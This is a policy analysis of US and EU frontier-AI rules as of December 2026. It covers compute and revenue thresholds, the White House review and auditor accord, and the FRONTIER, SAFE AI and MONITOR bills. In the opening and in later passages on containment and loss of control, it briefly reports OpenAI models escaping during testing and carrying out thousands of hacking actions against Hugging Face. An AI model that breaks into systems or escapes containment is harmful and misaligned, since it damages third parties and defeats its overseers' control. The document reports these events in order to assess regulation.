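Recent incidents don't strongly support either side. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between July 9 and 13. This shows that a closed laboratory's models can cause harm without being published. But these models escaped during testing, and officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a review might have come too late to prevent the escape.

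### Would developers publish to avoid review?

An exemption for open release rewards publishing, at least in theory, and Qiu and colleagues calculate how large the reward has to be. In their model, a developer prefers meeting the openness threshold θ to staying closed if the burden of regulation, p, satisfies

p > θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

As before, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning, and c is the cost of running it. The new terms are δ, the share of revenue the developer keeps from a closed model, and ε, the reputation it gains from an open one. The terms in brackets are the developer's net cost of opening its model fully, which is the cost of preparing the release plus the lost revenue, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on servers.

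One of the paper's examples uses α₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01. Suppose also that fine-tuning adds nothing (α₁ = 1), that the developer keeps all revenue from a closed model (δ = 1), and that the threshold is a fairly low θ = 0.2. Then

p > 0.2 × (1 + 0.89) = 0.378

Revenue in this example is 1, so the developer would choose to publish only if the review cost at least about 38% of revenue. If a model sells steadily for a year, a 30-day delay costs around 8% of that year's revenue. On these numbers, the exemption wouldn't persuade a company with a valuable closed model to open it. It could influence a company that was already close to publishing, perhaps because it earns its money elsewhere, as the chip maker Nvidia does.

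The result depends on strong assumptions. More than half of the 38% comes from assuming that a better AI model costs proportionally more to release, because the researchers count documentation and safety work as part of that cost. Without that assumption, the figure is about 18%, still twice the cost of the delay. The researchers' model has one scale of openness, one developer and one fine-tuner, and it leaves out safety risks. It therefore can't show whether more open releases would be good or how Chinese rivals would respond. It also assumes that the developer knows θ, but the White House hasn't published what counts as "open", so a license like Meta's, which doesn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, may or may not qualify for the White House's.

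The burden p could be negative. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that they regard as "government-approved". If a review helps sales, exempting open models gives developers a reason to keep their models closed, when an exemption would normally encourage them to release their models openly.

### The developers who weren't invited

Smaller and open-source companies were generally absent from the preview, according to Semafor reporting cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On September 9, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked President Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argue that secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" and could entrench the largest companies' models.

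Exempt developers complain because, without the text of the rules, they can't confirm that they are exempt, learn whether they may opt in, or see how the government chooses partners for early access. Small developers of closed models have a more direct problem, because the rules may cover them. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies that weren't briefed will stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

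Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, replied that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. That distinction is sound, because developers could game the hacking tests if they were published, but knowing the definition of an open model would not help them do so.

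### The exemption and the auditors in December 2026

No change to the exemption is publicly known as of early December. In September, the administration announced a second arrangement, an accord that selects companies in a different way. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) describes the accord and notes open questions about enforcement. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force overseeing the accord, the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force, adopted its charter in October.

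On December 3 the task force and the accord's six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on deadlines. By December 31 each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also agreed to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

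The auditor deadline covers whoever signed, so nobody has to count operations or take a hacking test to see if it applies. None of the six signatories is a university, volunteer project or small publisher of open models. But a company can stay out by not signing, and a new frontier laboratory isn't covered until it joins. Microsoft attended the August briefing, according to TechCentral.ie, but isn't a signatory.

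The accord still applies to signatories that publish model weights. Nvidia, which Mitchell calls a top US developer of open-weight models, has to hire an auditor even though the August framework exempts those models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that refers to "model safety" without distinguishing open models from closed ones. An auditor could therefore examine how Nvidia tests an open model before publishing it. The promised controls suit open models less well, because they are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and Nvidia can't monitor what a downloaded copy does on someone else's machine.

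## Bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026: spending tests and tiers

The White House framework and accord are voluntary, and only Congress can impose a nationwide duty on developers that decline to take part. Since September 2025, its members have put forward more than half a dozen bills and drafts on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed one of the earliest of these bills on September 29, 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a program that tests AI systems for the likelihood of incidents, with some of the tests classified, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts open-source release as deployment. Developers could not deploy a covered system without complying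 with the program, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity.

Treating open release as deployment makes sense for testing before release, but it makes less sense for the penalty. If a court counted copies that people had already downloaded as continued deployment, the publisher of an open model could not stop the daily fines, while a closed developer could stop them by switching its model off. The minimum fine of a million dollars a day would also be the same for a non-profit as for a large company.

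A year later, senators said that three AI proposals, including a Hawley safety bill, were not moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Two House texts, seven weeks apart

The House produced more detailed definitions. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to a LawAI commentary, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office presented the draft as a way to turn the leading state laws into national standards.

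On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). The bill came seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The draft and the bill both use the states' definition of a frontier model, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, but they sort developers differently.

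| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and had over $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months |
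| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months |

Each higher tier of the FRONTIER Act adds to the duties of the tiers below it:

- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It also reports critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
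- A large frontier developer publishes and follows a safety framework, hires an independent auditor every year, and registers with the department. It also reports on the risks of using its models internally, normally every three months.
- A very large frontier developer pays a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate. The organization reports at least every six months.

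Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That describes the upper tiers well, but the lowest tier has no size test, so its coverage depends on who counts as having trained a frontier model.

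### A laboratory with money but no revenue

Critics of revenue tests wanted Congress to count spending because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI started in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring and had no product. Under the June draft, such a company would not be a frontier developer, however much computing power it used. It would not have to tell the government if thieves copied its model's weights. A startup that earned billions in its first year would not be covered until the following January, because the draft counts only revenue from the previous calendar year.

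The FRONTIER Act would put a frontier laboratory with no revenue in its lowest tier. Suppose a laboratory has spent $3 billion in three years, trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned nothing. It passes the spending test for a large frontier developer three times over but fails the revenue test, and the bill requires both. The laboratory would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor, or have to register.

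The transparency report must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, but only those it carried out under its safety framework. A developer without a framework could therefore report its model's languages and intended uses but nothing about safety tests. The bill also requires regular reports on internal use only from large frontier developers, though these reports matter most for a laboratory that has not released anything.

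The revenue condition is hard to defend as protection for small developers, because a developer that spends a billion dollars on AI in three years is not small. Removing the condition from the middle tier would extend the tier to laboratories without revenue, but not to volunteer projects or university groups of ordinary means. Letting developers qualify by meeting either the spending or the revenue condition would be a worse fix, because a university with large hospital revenue would then enter the middle tier after training a single frontier model.

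The gap may be narrower than it looks, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". A laboratory with $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest earns $40 million a year, which would take it past $50 million in 15 months if interest counts. Accountants usually report interest separately from sales, so the laboratory could argue that interest doesn't count. A bill that relies on a spending test shouldn't let its effect depend on whether interest is revenue.

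The following cases compare the two texts:

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue and $3 billion in spending over three years | Not covered | Lowest tier |
| Non-profit with $20 million in yearly revenue and $167 million in spending over three years | Not covered | Lowest tier |
| Company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $300 million in spending over three years | Large | Lowest tier |
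| Company with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years | Lowest tier | Large |

The third and fourth rows show the main advantage of the change. The June draft puts the heavier duties on the company with more sales, while the FRONTIER Act puts them on the company that invests more in AI.

### What counts as spending

The bill counts money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating any kind of AI. The proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only research on general-purpose models. Under the bill, a car maker's work on self-driving cars would count, though only after the company had trained a frontier model. Chips bought for AI development count in full when the company pays for them, even if its accounts spread the cost over several years. Donated computing apparently doesn't count toward the recipient's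 total, because the recipient hasn't paid for it. That favors volunteer projects, since SB 1047 would have counted their donated computing at market prices.

Developers check both totals on the first day of each month, looking back 36 months. A startup that spends $100 million a month reaches the spending threshold after ten months. If it also has enough revenue, it then has 90 days to publish its framework. Monthly checks avoid the sudden change that a calendar-year test causes every January. Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, the test also excludes planned spending, so nobody has to decide whether an unfunded proposal is a plan.

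Affiliates' revenue and spending count too, but the definition of an affiliate appears to contain a mistake. It covers an entity that controls another, is controlled by another, or shares an owner with another, in each case "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a company that owns a laboratory directly but includes one that owns it through a holding company. The states' definition includes direct control, and the drafters probably meant to include it too. Without it, a laboratory with no sales could stay in the lowest tier even if its parent company earned billions.

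### Fine-tuners depend on one phrase

California's definition covers a developer only if it used the threshold amount of computing power itself, so a startup that spends $139,000 fine-tuning an open frontier model has no duties there. Neither House text clearly repeats that condition.

The June draft covers anyone with enough revenue who "has trained" a frontier model, and it counts the original training run toward a model's total. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so a university with $2 billion in revenue that lightly fine-tuned such a model could arguably be a large frontier developer. The $50 million revenue minimum would at least exclude small startups and volunteer groups.

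The FRONTIER Act removes that minimum from the lowest tier but requires a frontier developer to have trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the technical specifications. As with California's condition, the natural reading is that the developer's own training must have used that much. But the specifications also count the original training run, so a fine-tuner can't be completely sure it is excluded. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds to the doubt by omitting the phrase and describing a frontier developer as any entity that has trained such a model.

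A developer in any tier that guesses wrong could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's condition. It could also define "entity". The bill uses that word for developers and "person" elsewhere, which suggests that private individuals are not covered but doesn't settle the question.

The FRONTIER Act is also broader than the 2024 federal proposal because it applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" instead of to US persons. A Chinese company that trained an open model above the threshold and offered it to American users would probably have to publish a report, though the government might struggle to collect a fine.

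### When publishing weights triggers a report

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open models. As in California, publishing weights counts as deploying a model, and the duty to report falls on the frontier developer, not on hosting sites.

Sharing a model doesn't count as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. Members of a joint project can therefore exchange unfinished weights, and a developer can give a model to outside testers, without first writing a report. The exception is harder to apply when a group posts an early version for its contributors on a site where anyone can download it, because the purpose may be development but the result is the same as a public release. The exception would be clearer if it applied only when the developer limits access to named participants. That would also stop a company from describing a large public trial as an evaluation.

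The bill also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report. A company that already sells access to a closed model therefore has to report again when it publishes the weights, if the release requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This addresses the gap in the White House framework for closed models that later become open. A developer that publishes weights from the start needs only one report, so the clause doesn't penalize open release itself.

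Whether a new assessment is necessary is a matter of judgment until the Commerce Department writes criteria, which it has 180 days to do. The best criterion would be the first public release of a frontier model's weights. A developer could apply that without legal advice, and people who later quantize or fine-tune the published copy would not have to report unless they are frontier developers themselves.

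Two parts of the bill's definition of a critical safety incident also need clarifying for open models. The first covers unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft. Downloading and changing a published model is normally authorized, but a developer whose license bars certain uses could be unsure whether it must report someone who breaks those terms. Limiting this part to "nonpublic" weights, as the bill already does in the cybersecurity part of the safety framework, would solve the problem. The second is "loss of control" of a model, which the bill doesn't define. It presumably means a model acting against its developer's wishes, but anyone who publishes weights also gives up control of the model in the ordinary sense.

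The bill's emergency provision reaches people who modify models more broadly than any other part of the bill. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. Unless the order provides otherwise, the suspension would also cover versions that anyone makes by fine-tuning, quantizing, pruning or merging the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

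The order applies only to the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. A hobbyist who independently runs a quantized copy is probably not bound, but a hosting site that keeps distributing the model for its developer after receiving notice might be, and could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. If many people have already downloaded the model, the order could slow the spread of new copies but not remove existing ones.

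### Thresholds that officials can only raise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill also directs the official to set the thresholds at the level best suited to covering models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and leaving out those whose activities don't. This is unusually direct protection against over-inclusion. But the official has to set one number for everyone and can't exempt a particular developer whose model is plainly harmless.

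Open developers may also find it hard to show that their models add no catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, unless the source is another foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't argue that an older open model already gives the same answers, although the NTIA's idea of marginal risk would allow that argument.

The argument for a raise-only rule is that small developers can rely on it, because only Congress could lower the threshold to cover a university group or a startup. An official who can raise the threshold can also offset falling computing costs. At the rate of improvement that Heim and Koessler cite, a $139 million training run would cost about $35 million after four years and $4 million after ten and a half.

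The argument against it is that better training methods work in the opposite direction, by letting developers train dangerous models below the threshold. The official would have to consider these methods, since the bill lists "algorithmic" efficiency among the factors, but could only raise the threshold, even though the standard requires the law to keep up with danger in both directions.

A mistaken increase might also be hard to undo. Agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, which would restore the original threshold, but a developer could argue that a power to "increase" doesn't include a power to reduce. A cautious official might therefore hesitate to raise the threshold even with good reason.

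The July bill's treatment of state law makes these risks worse. The June draft would have blocked certain state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act sets no time limit, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If officials raised the federal threshold, states might not be able to restore incident reporting for developers it no longer covered.

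A fixed minimum in the statute, as in SB 1047, would make it safer to let officials raise or lower the compute threshold. If the minimum were 10^25 operations, counting only the developer's own compute, fine-tuners could still be sure the rule didn't cover them, and officials could respond to a moderate improvement in training methods without waiting for Congress.

### The three measures of December 2026

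After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing models and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan released a revised version of the July bill in November. The new version sets a minimum federal standard and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

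By early December it was one of three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Government staff placed inside companies | Independent organizations |
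| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Developers need approval before release |
| Stage | Revised text released in November | Outline published November 19, discussion draft in early December | New bill in early December |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The change on state law removes the worst effect of a raise-only threshold, because a state could cover developers that federal officials had left out. But an open developer couldn't rely on the federal threshold alone. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, as AB 1 proposes, and the federal threshold were 10^26, a developer between the two would have duties under California law but not under the federal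 rule.

The proposals' scope definitions have attracted much less attention than their powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, refers to "frontier labs" without giving a threshold. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss thresholds or mention an exemption for open models, but their comparison is short and could easily have left one out.

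These details matter more as the duties get heavier. A fine-tuner who misreads a reporting rule may have to file a late report, but one who misreads a licensing rule like MONITOR's may have released a model illegally. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. If it didn't specify who is liable for a modified copy, it would revive the dispute over derivative models that divided supporters and critics of SB 1047. Once Congress had fixed the phrase about computing power, the FRONTIER Act's definitions would be a reasonable starting point for all three.

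The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Trahan is still talking with Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

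## Which developers the definitions reach in 2026

How many developers each definition covers depends on training runs that companies rarely describe in public. The best outside count comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates the training compute of published models. Its list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations has 33 entries from 12 developers, the newest from mid-2025. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI marks the Claude figure as speculative. A third model, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, has an estimate of about 5 × 10^26. In September 2026 it was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of.

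All three of these models were released with closed weights. At least four of the 33 have downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2, which xAI published a year after its release. Open models are much more common at lower levels of training compute. In an earlier count of 81 models above 10^23 operations, Epoch AI found that almost half had published weights, and most of those used between 10^23 and 10^24 operations.

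Two of the newer Chinese open models are just under the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24. In July Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters on each token as Kimi K2 did, about 3.2%, it would pass the European threshold after 19 trillion training tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 after 186 trillion. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 may well be above the European threshold but is very unlikely to be above the American one.

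### Estimating a run that nobody described

Epoch AI works from whatever the developer has disclosed. For most open models, it can put the published parameter and token counts into the standard formula. If a company describes its hardware instead, the calculation is

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

where utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting existing models for "sovereign AI", gives a small example. One training stage used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds, at a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and 30% utilization, which comes to about 1.15 × 10^20 operations. For the project's larger model, utilization figures measured stage by stage gave a total 2.2 times as high as assuming 30% throughout. Two honest calculations of the same project can therefore differ by more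 than a factor of two.

Many companies disclose too little for either method, so Epoch AI estimates their models' training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known figures, leaving each one out in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold, while the actual figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it.

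Reasoning models don't get even this kind of estimate, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use for each answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are on the list because Epoch AI infers that they were built on base models of that size. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they are above it.

The errors matter most for the largest closed models. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and an error of average size would put the true figure at 1.5 × 10^26. Its August 2026 table has no compute estimate for most of the year's closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. For these, spending is a rough guide. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A run of 10^26 operations at $139 million would take 0.3% of that, so OpenAI has very likely passed the threshold by now.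 The same is probably true of the other four laboratories that Epoch AI counts at the frontier of AI compute: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI.

### Two companies, or eight, or none

When California enacted SB 53 in 2025, published accounts disagreed about which developers it covered. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, report that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, and name OpenAI and xAI as the developers of recent ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no existing model met the threshold, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above training runs at the time. But it also says the law already covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

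Brookings is wrong about the compute. Grok-3 had passed 10^26 seven months before Newsom signed the bill, and even GPT-4, from 2023, was only about a factor of five below. Revenue matters only for a developer that has already met the compute test, but Brookings seems to have counted companies as if meeting the revenue test were enough. If no model had qualified, SB 53 would have covered only companies that had started a large enough run without finishing it. Unfinished runs are the best defense of the higher count, because a company becomes a frontier developer when such a run starts, which can be months before outsiders hear of the model. Still, the companies Brookings names don't include xAI, which had the firmest compute estimate.

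The shorter list isn't certain either. Epoch AI's current figures put both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 below 10^26 operations, so whether OpenAI was covered in 2025 depends on estimates that could fall on either side of the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) names no developers and refers to "a handful" of models above the threshold. The think tank Third Way counted seven frontier models in 2026, but it meant state-of-the-art models, not those above a particular number of operations.

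Counting models is also different from counting developers. Epoch AI treats a base model and everything built on it as one model, so fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B don't add to its count of 33. The count would be far larger under a law that counted the base model's compute toward each fine-tuned version.

### Thirty models by 2027, two hundred by 2030

Crowell & Moring also repeats a widely cited forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The original is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which builds the forecast in three steps:

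1. It projects the largest training run of each year from spending on the computing cluster, the performance that a dollar buys and the length of the run. In the median scenario this run grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. It assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top.
3. It projects how many notable models developers will publish each year, draws that many from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

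| Models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios differ in how much companies invest in the largest training run, how many notable models developers publish each year, and how many of those come close to the largest. The number of models published affects the 2030 count more than investment does, although the investment figures are far apart. The largest cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median and about $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI first set the median and aggressive figures higher, but lowered them after finding that the training runs would need an implausible amount of electricity.

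The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations. This restriction makes little difference near the frontier but a large one far below it. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations, and Epoch AI classed only 156 of them as notable. A separate forecast of released models gives a median of 81 above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 (90% range 45 to 148) and 165 above the European threshold of 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306).

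On public evidence, the median scenario looks too high so far. It projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but published estimates identify only Grok-3, Grok 4 and possibly Claude Opus 4. Laboratories may be keeping other such models secret, or they may have put their compute elsewhere. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to very large runs, and notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals. The conservative figure of ten by the start of 2027, now less than a month away, may be closer to what outsiders can confirm.

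### What the forecast means for a fixed threshold

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. At the same ratio, the 235 models in the median forecast for 2030 would come from about 85 developers. That is a large group for an agency that expected to deal with a handful of companies. It still doesn't include hobbyists, because a training run that costs $139 million today would cost about $63 million at the start of 2030 if computing gets cheaper at the rate Epoch AI expects.

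A revenue test changes little at first. Of the 12 developers, probably nine are, or belong to, companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The exceptions are Inflection, Mistral and China's Z.ai, none of which has a published estimate above 10^26. xAI and Anthropic, the two companies with estimates above that level, both exceed the revenue threshold. The revenue test would start to matter as the frontier moves past the compute threshold and smaller companies reach it. Under SB 53, these companies would have to publish basic facts and report incidents, but they would not need a safety framework. Without a revenue test, the heavier duties would apply to them too, unless legislators raised the compute threshold.

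Fine-tuners don't affect this forecast as long as the law counts only a developer's own compute. If it also counted the base model's compute, the forecast would be useless, because a single open model above 10^26 could add thousands of covered developers in a few months. Grok-3 could become such a model. In August 2025 xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said the company would publish its weights in about six months, and anyone who fine-tunes it starts with a model at 4.6 times the threshold.

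### A threshold that follows the largest model

A rule could instead cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model of the day. One input to Epoch AI's forecast is the number of notable models above that line in 2030, which is 11 in the median scenario, 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. By then, the fixed threshold of 10^26 would be adding roughly 78 models a year. A relative threshold therefore keeps the number of covered models small without amendments to the law.

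The rule would have been stricter at first, though. In July 2024 the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so a 10% threshold would have stood at 5 × 10^24. That would have covered both Llama 3.1 405B and the 70-billion-parameter version, at about 6.3 × 10^24. Grok-3 would then have raised the threshold ninefold in a day, to 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model identical to Llama 3.1 405B would no longer have been covered.

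The main weakness of a relative threshold is that it rises when a competitor trains a bigger model, even though the danger of other models doesn't fall. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the 10% threshold would reach 1.25 × 10^27 operations after two years. Training at that scale would cost about a billion dollars, even allowing for cheaper computing. Universities and volunteer groups would be well below the threshold, but a company that spent $900 million on a model would also be exempt.

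Developers would also have to know the size of the largest run, and the public record on that has hardly changed since Grok 4. A definition based on rank has the same problem. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. That works well for researchers, who can fill in the ranking later, but a company planning a run can't tell whether its model will rank ninth or eleventh.

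Regulators could avoid both problems by converting the relative rule into a specific number each year. An agency that receives confidential reports could set the next year's threshold at a tenth of the largest reported run and publish it in advance. A cap that the legislature sets would keep one enormous run from raising the threshold enough to exempt every other developer. A fixed minimum would protect small developers if the largest runs stopped growing.

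### Five definitions and seven developers

The table below applies the definitions to developers as they stood in 2026, treating the BIS proposal and the FRONTIER Act as if they were in force. The university example is Apertus, an open model that two Swiss universities and a national supercomputing center released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The non-profit example is OLMo 2 32B from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, which took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The example of a laboratory without revenue is Safe Superintelligence as it was in 2025. In the European column, "light" duties are the copyright policy and training summary, and "full" duties include those for systemic risk. A question mark means the answer depends on unclear wording or on facts that aren't public.

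| Developer and compute | BIS proposal | EU rules | SB 53 | White House framework | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer fine-tuner, about 2 × 10^20 | No | No | No | No | No (?) |
| University: Apertus, 6.3 × 10^24 | No | Light (?) | No | No | No |
| Non-profit: Ai2, 1.2 × 10^24 | No | Light (?) | No | No | No |
| Mid-sized company: Mistral, 2.1 × 10^25 | No | Full (?) | No | No | No |
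| Chinese laboratory: DeepSeek, 9.7 × 10^24 | No | Light or full (?) | No | No (?) | No |
| Very large company: Meta, at least 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes, for its clusters | Full | Full duties (?) | Closed models only (?) | Top tier (?) |
| No revenue: Safe Superintelligence, unknown | Yes (?) | No, until it plans a release (?) | Basic duties (?) | Yes, if its model is strong enough (?) | Lowest tier (?) |

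The only doubt about the volunteer comes from the FRONTIER Act's phrase about computing power, and it matters only if the base model is above 10^26. For the university and the non-profit, it is unclear whether giving a model away for research counts as a commercial activity. Even if it does, they owe only the two light duties, because both publish under licenses that qualify for the open-source exemption.

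Apertus falls narrowly below Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations. A repeat trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would exceed it and lose the exemption. Under the American threshold, the same universities could train a model with fifteen times as much compute before anyone had to report. California's AB 1 would match the European threshold, which would leave a university project like Apertus at 63% of the limit.

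The estimate for Mistral is imprecise, and dividing it by the average error would put it just under 10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek is 3% below the threshold, a smaller gap than the 30% error the EU allows in a developer's own estimate. DeepSeek's total would also have to include the compute it used to generate any non-public training data with other models, which outsiders can't count. Either company could therefore have all of the EU's duties or far fewer, depending on numbers that only the company knows.

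The White House column is the hardest to fill in. DeepSeek has a question mark there because the reported exemption may apply only to American open models, in which case the review might cover DeepSeek, but the review is voluntary and aimed at state-of-the-art models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ahead of the other open models. Meta's entry depends on Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Nobody outside Meta knows how much compute it took to train, so Meta's SB 53 and FRONTIER Act cells are also uncertain.

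No American definition in the table clearly reaches a volunteer, a university or a non-profit. Most of the uncertainty about heavy duties concerns companies that can afford to find out whether those duties apply to them. Small open developers fare better than the early drafts of SB 1047 or the objections to the BIS proposal suggested they would, mostly because the threshold is still high compared with what they spend.

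### Too broad and too narrow at once

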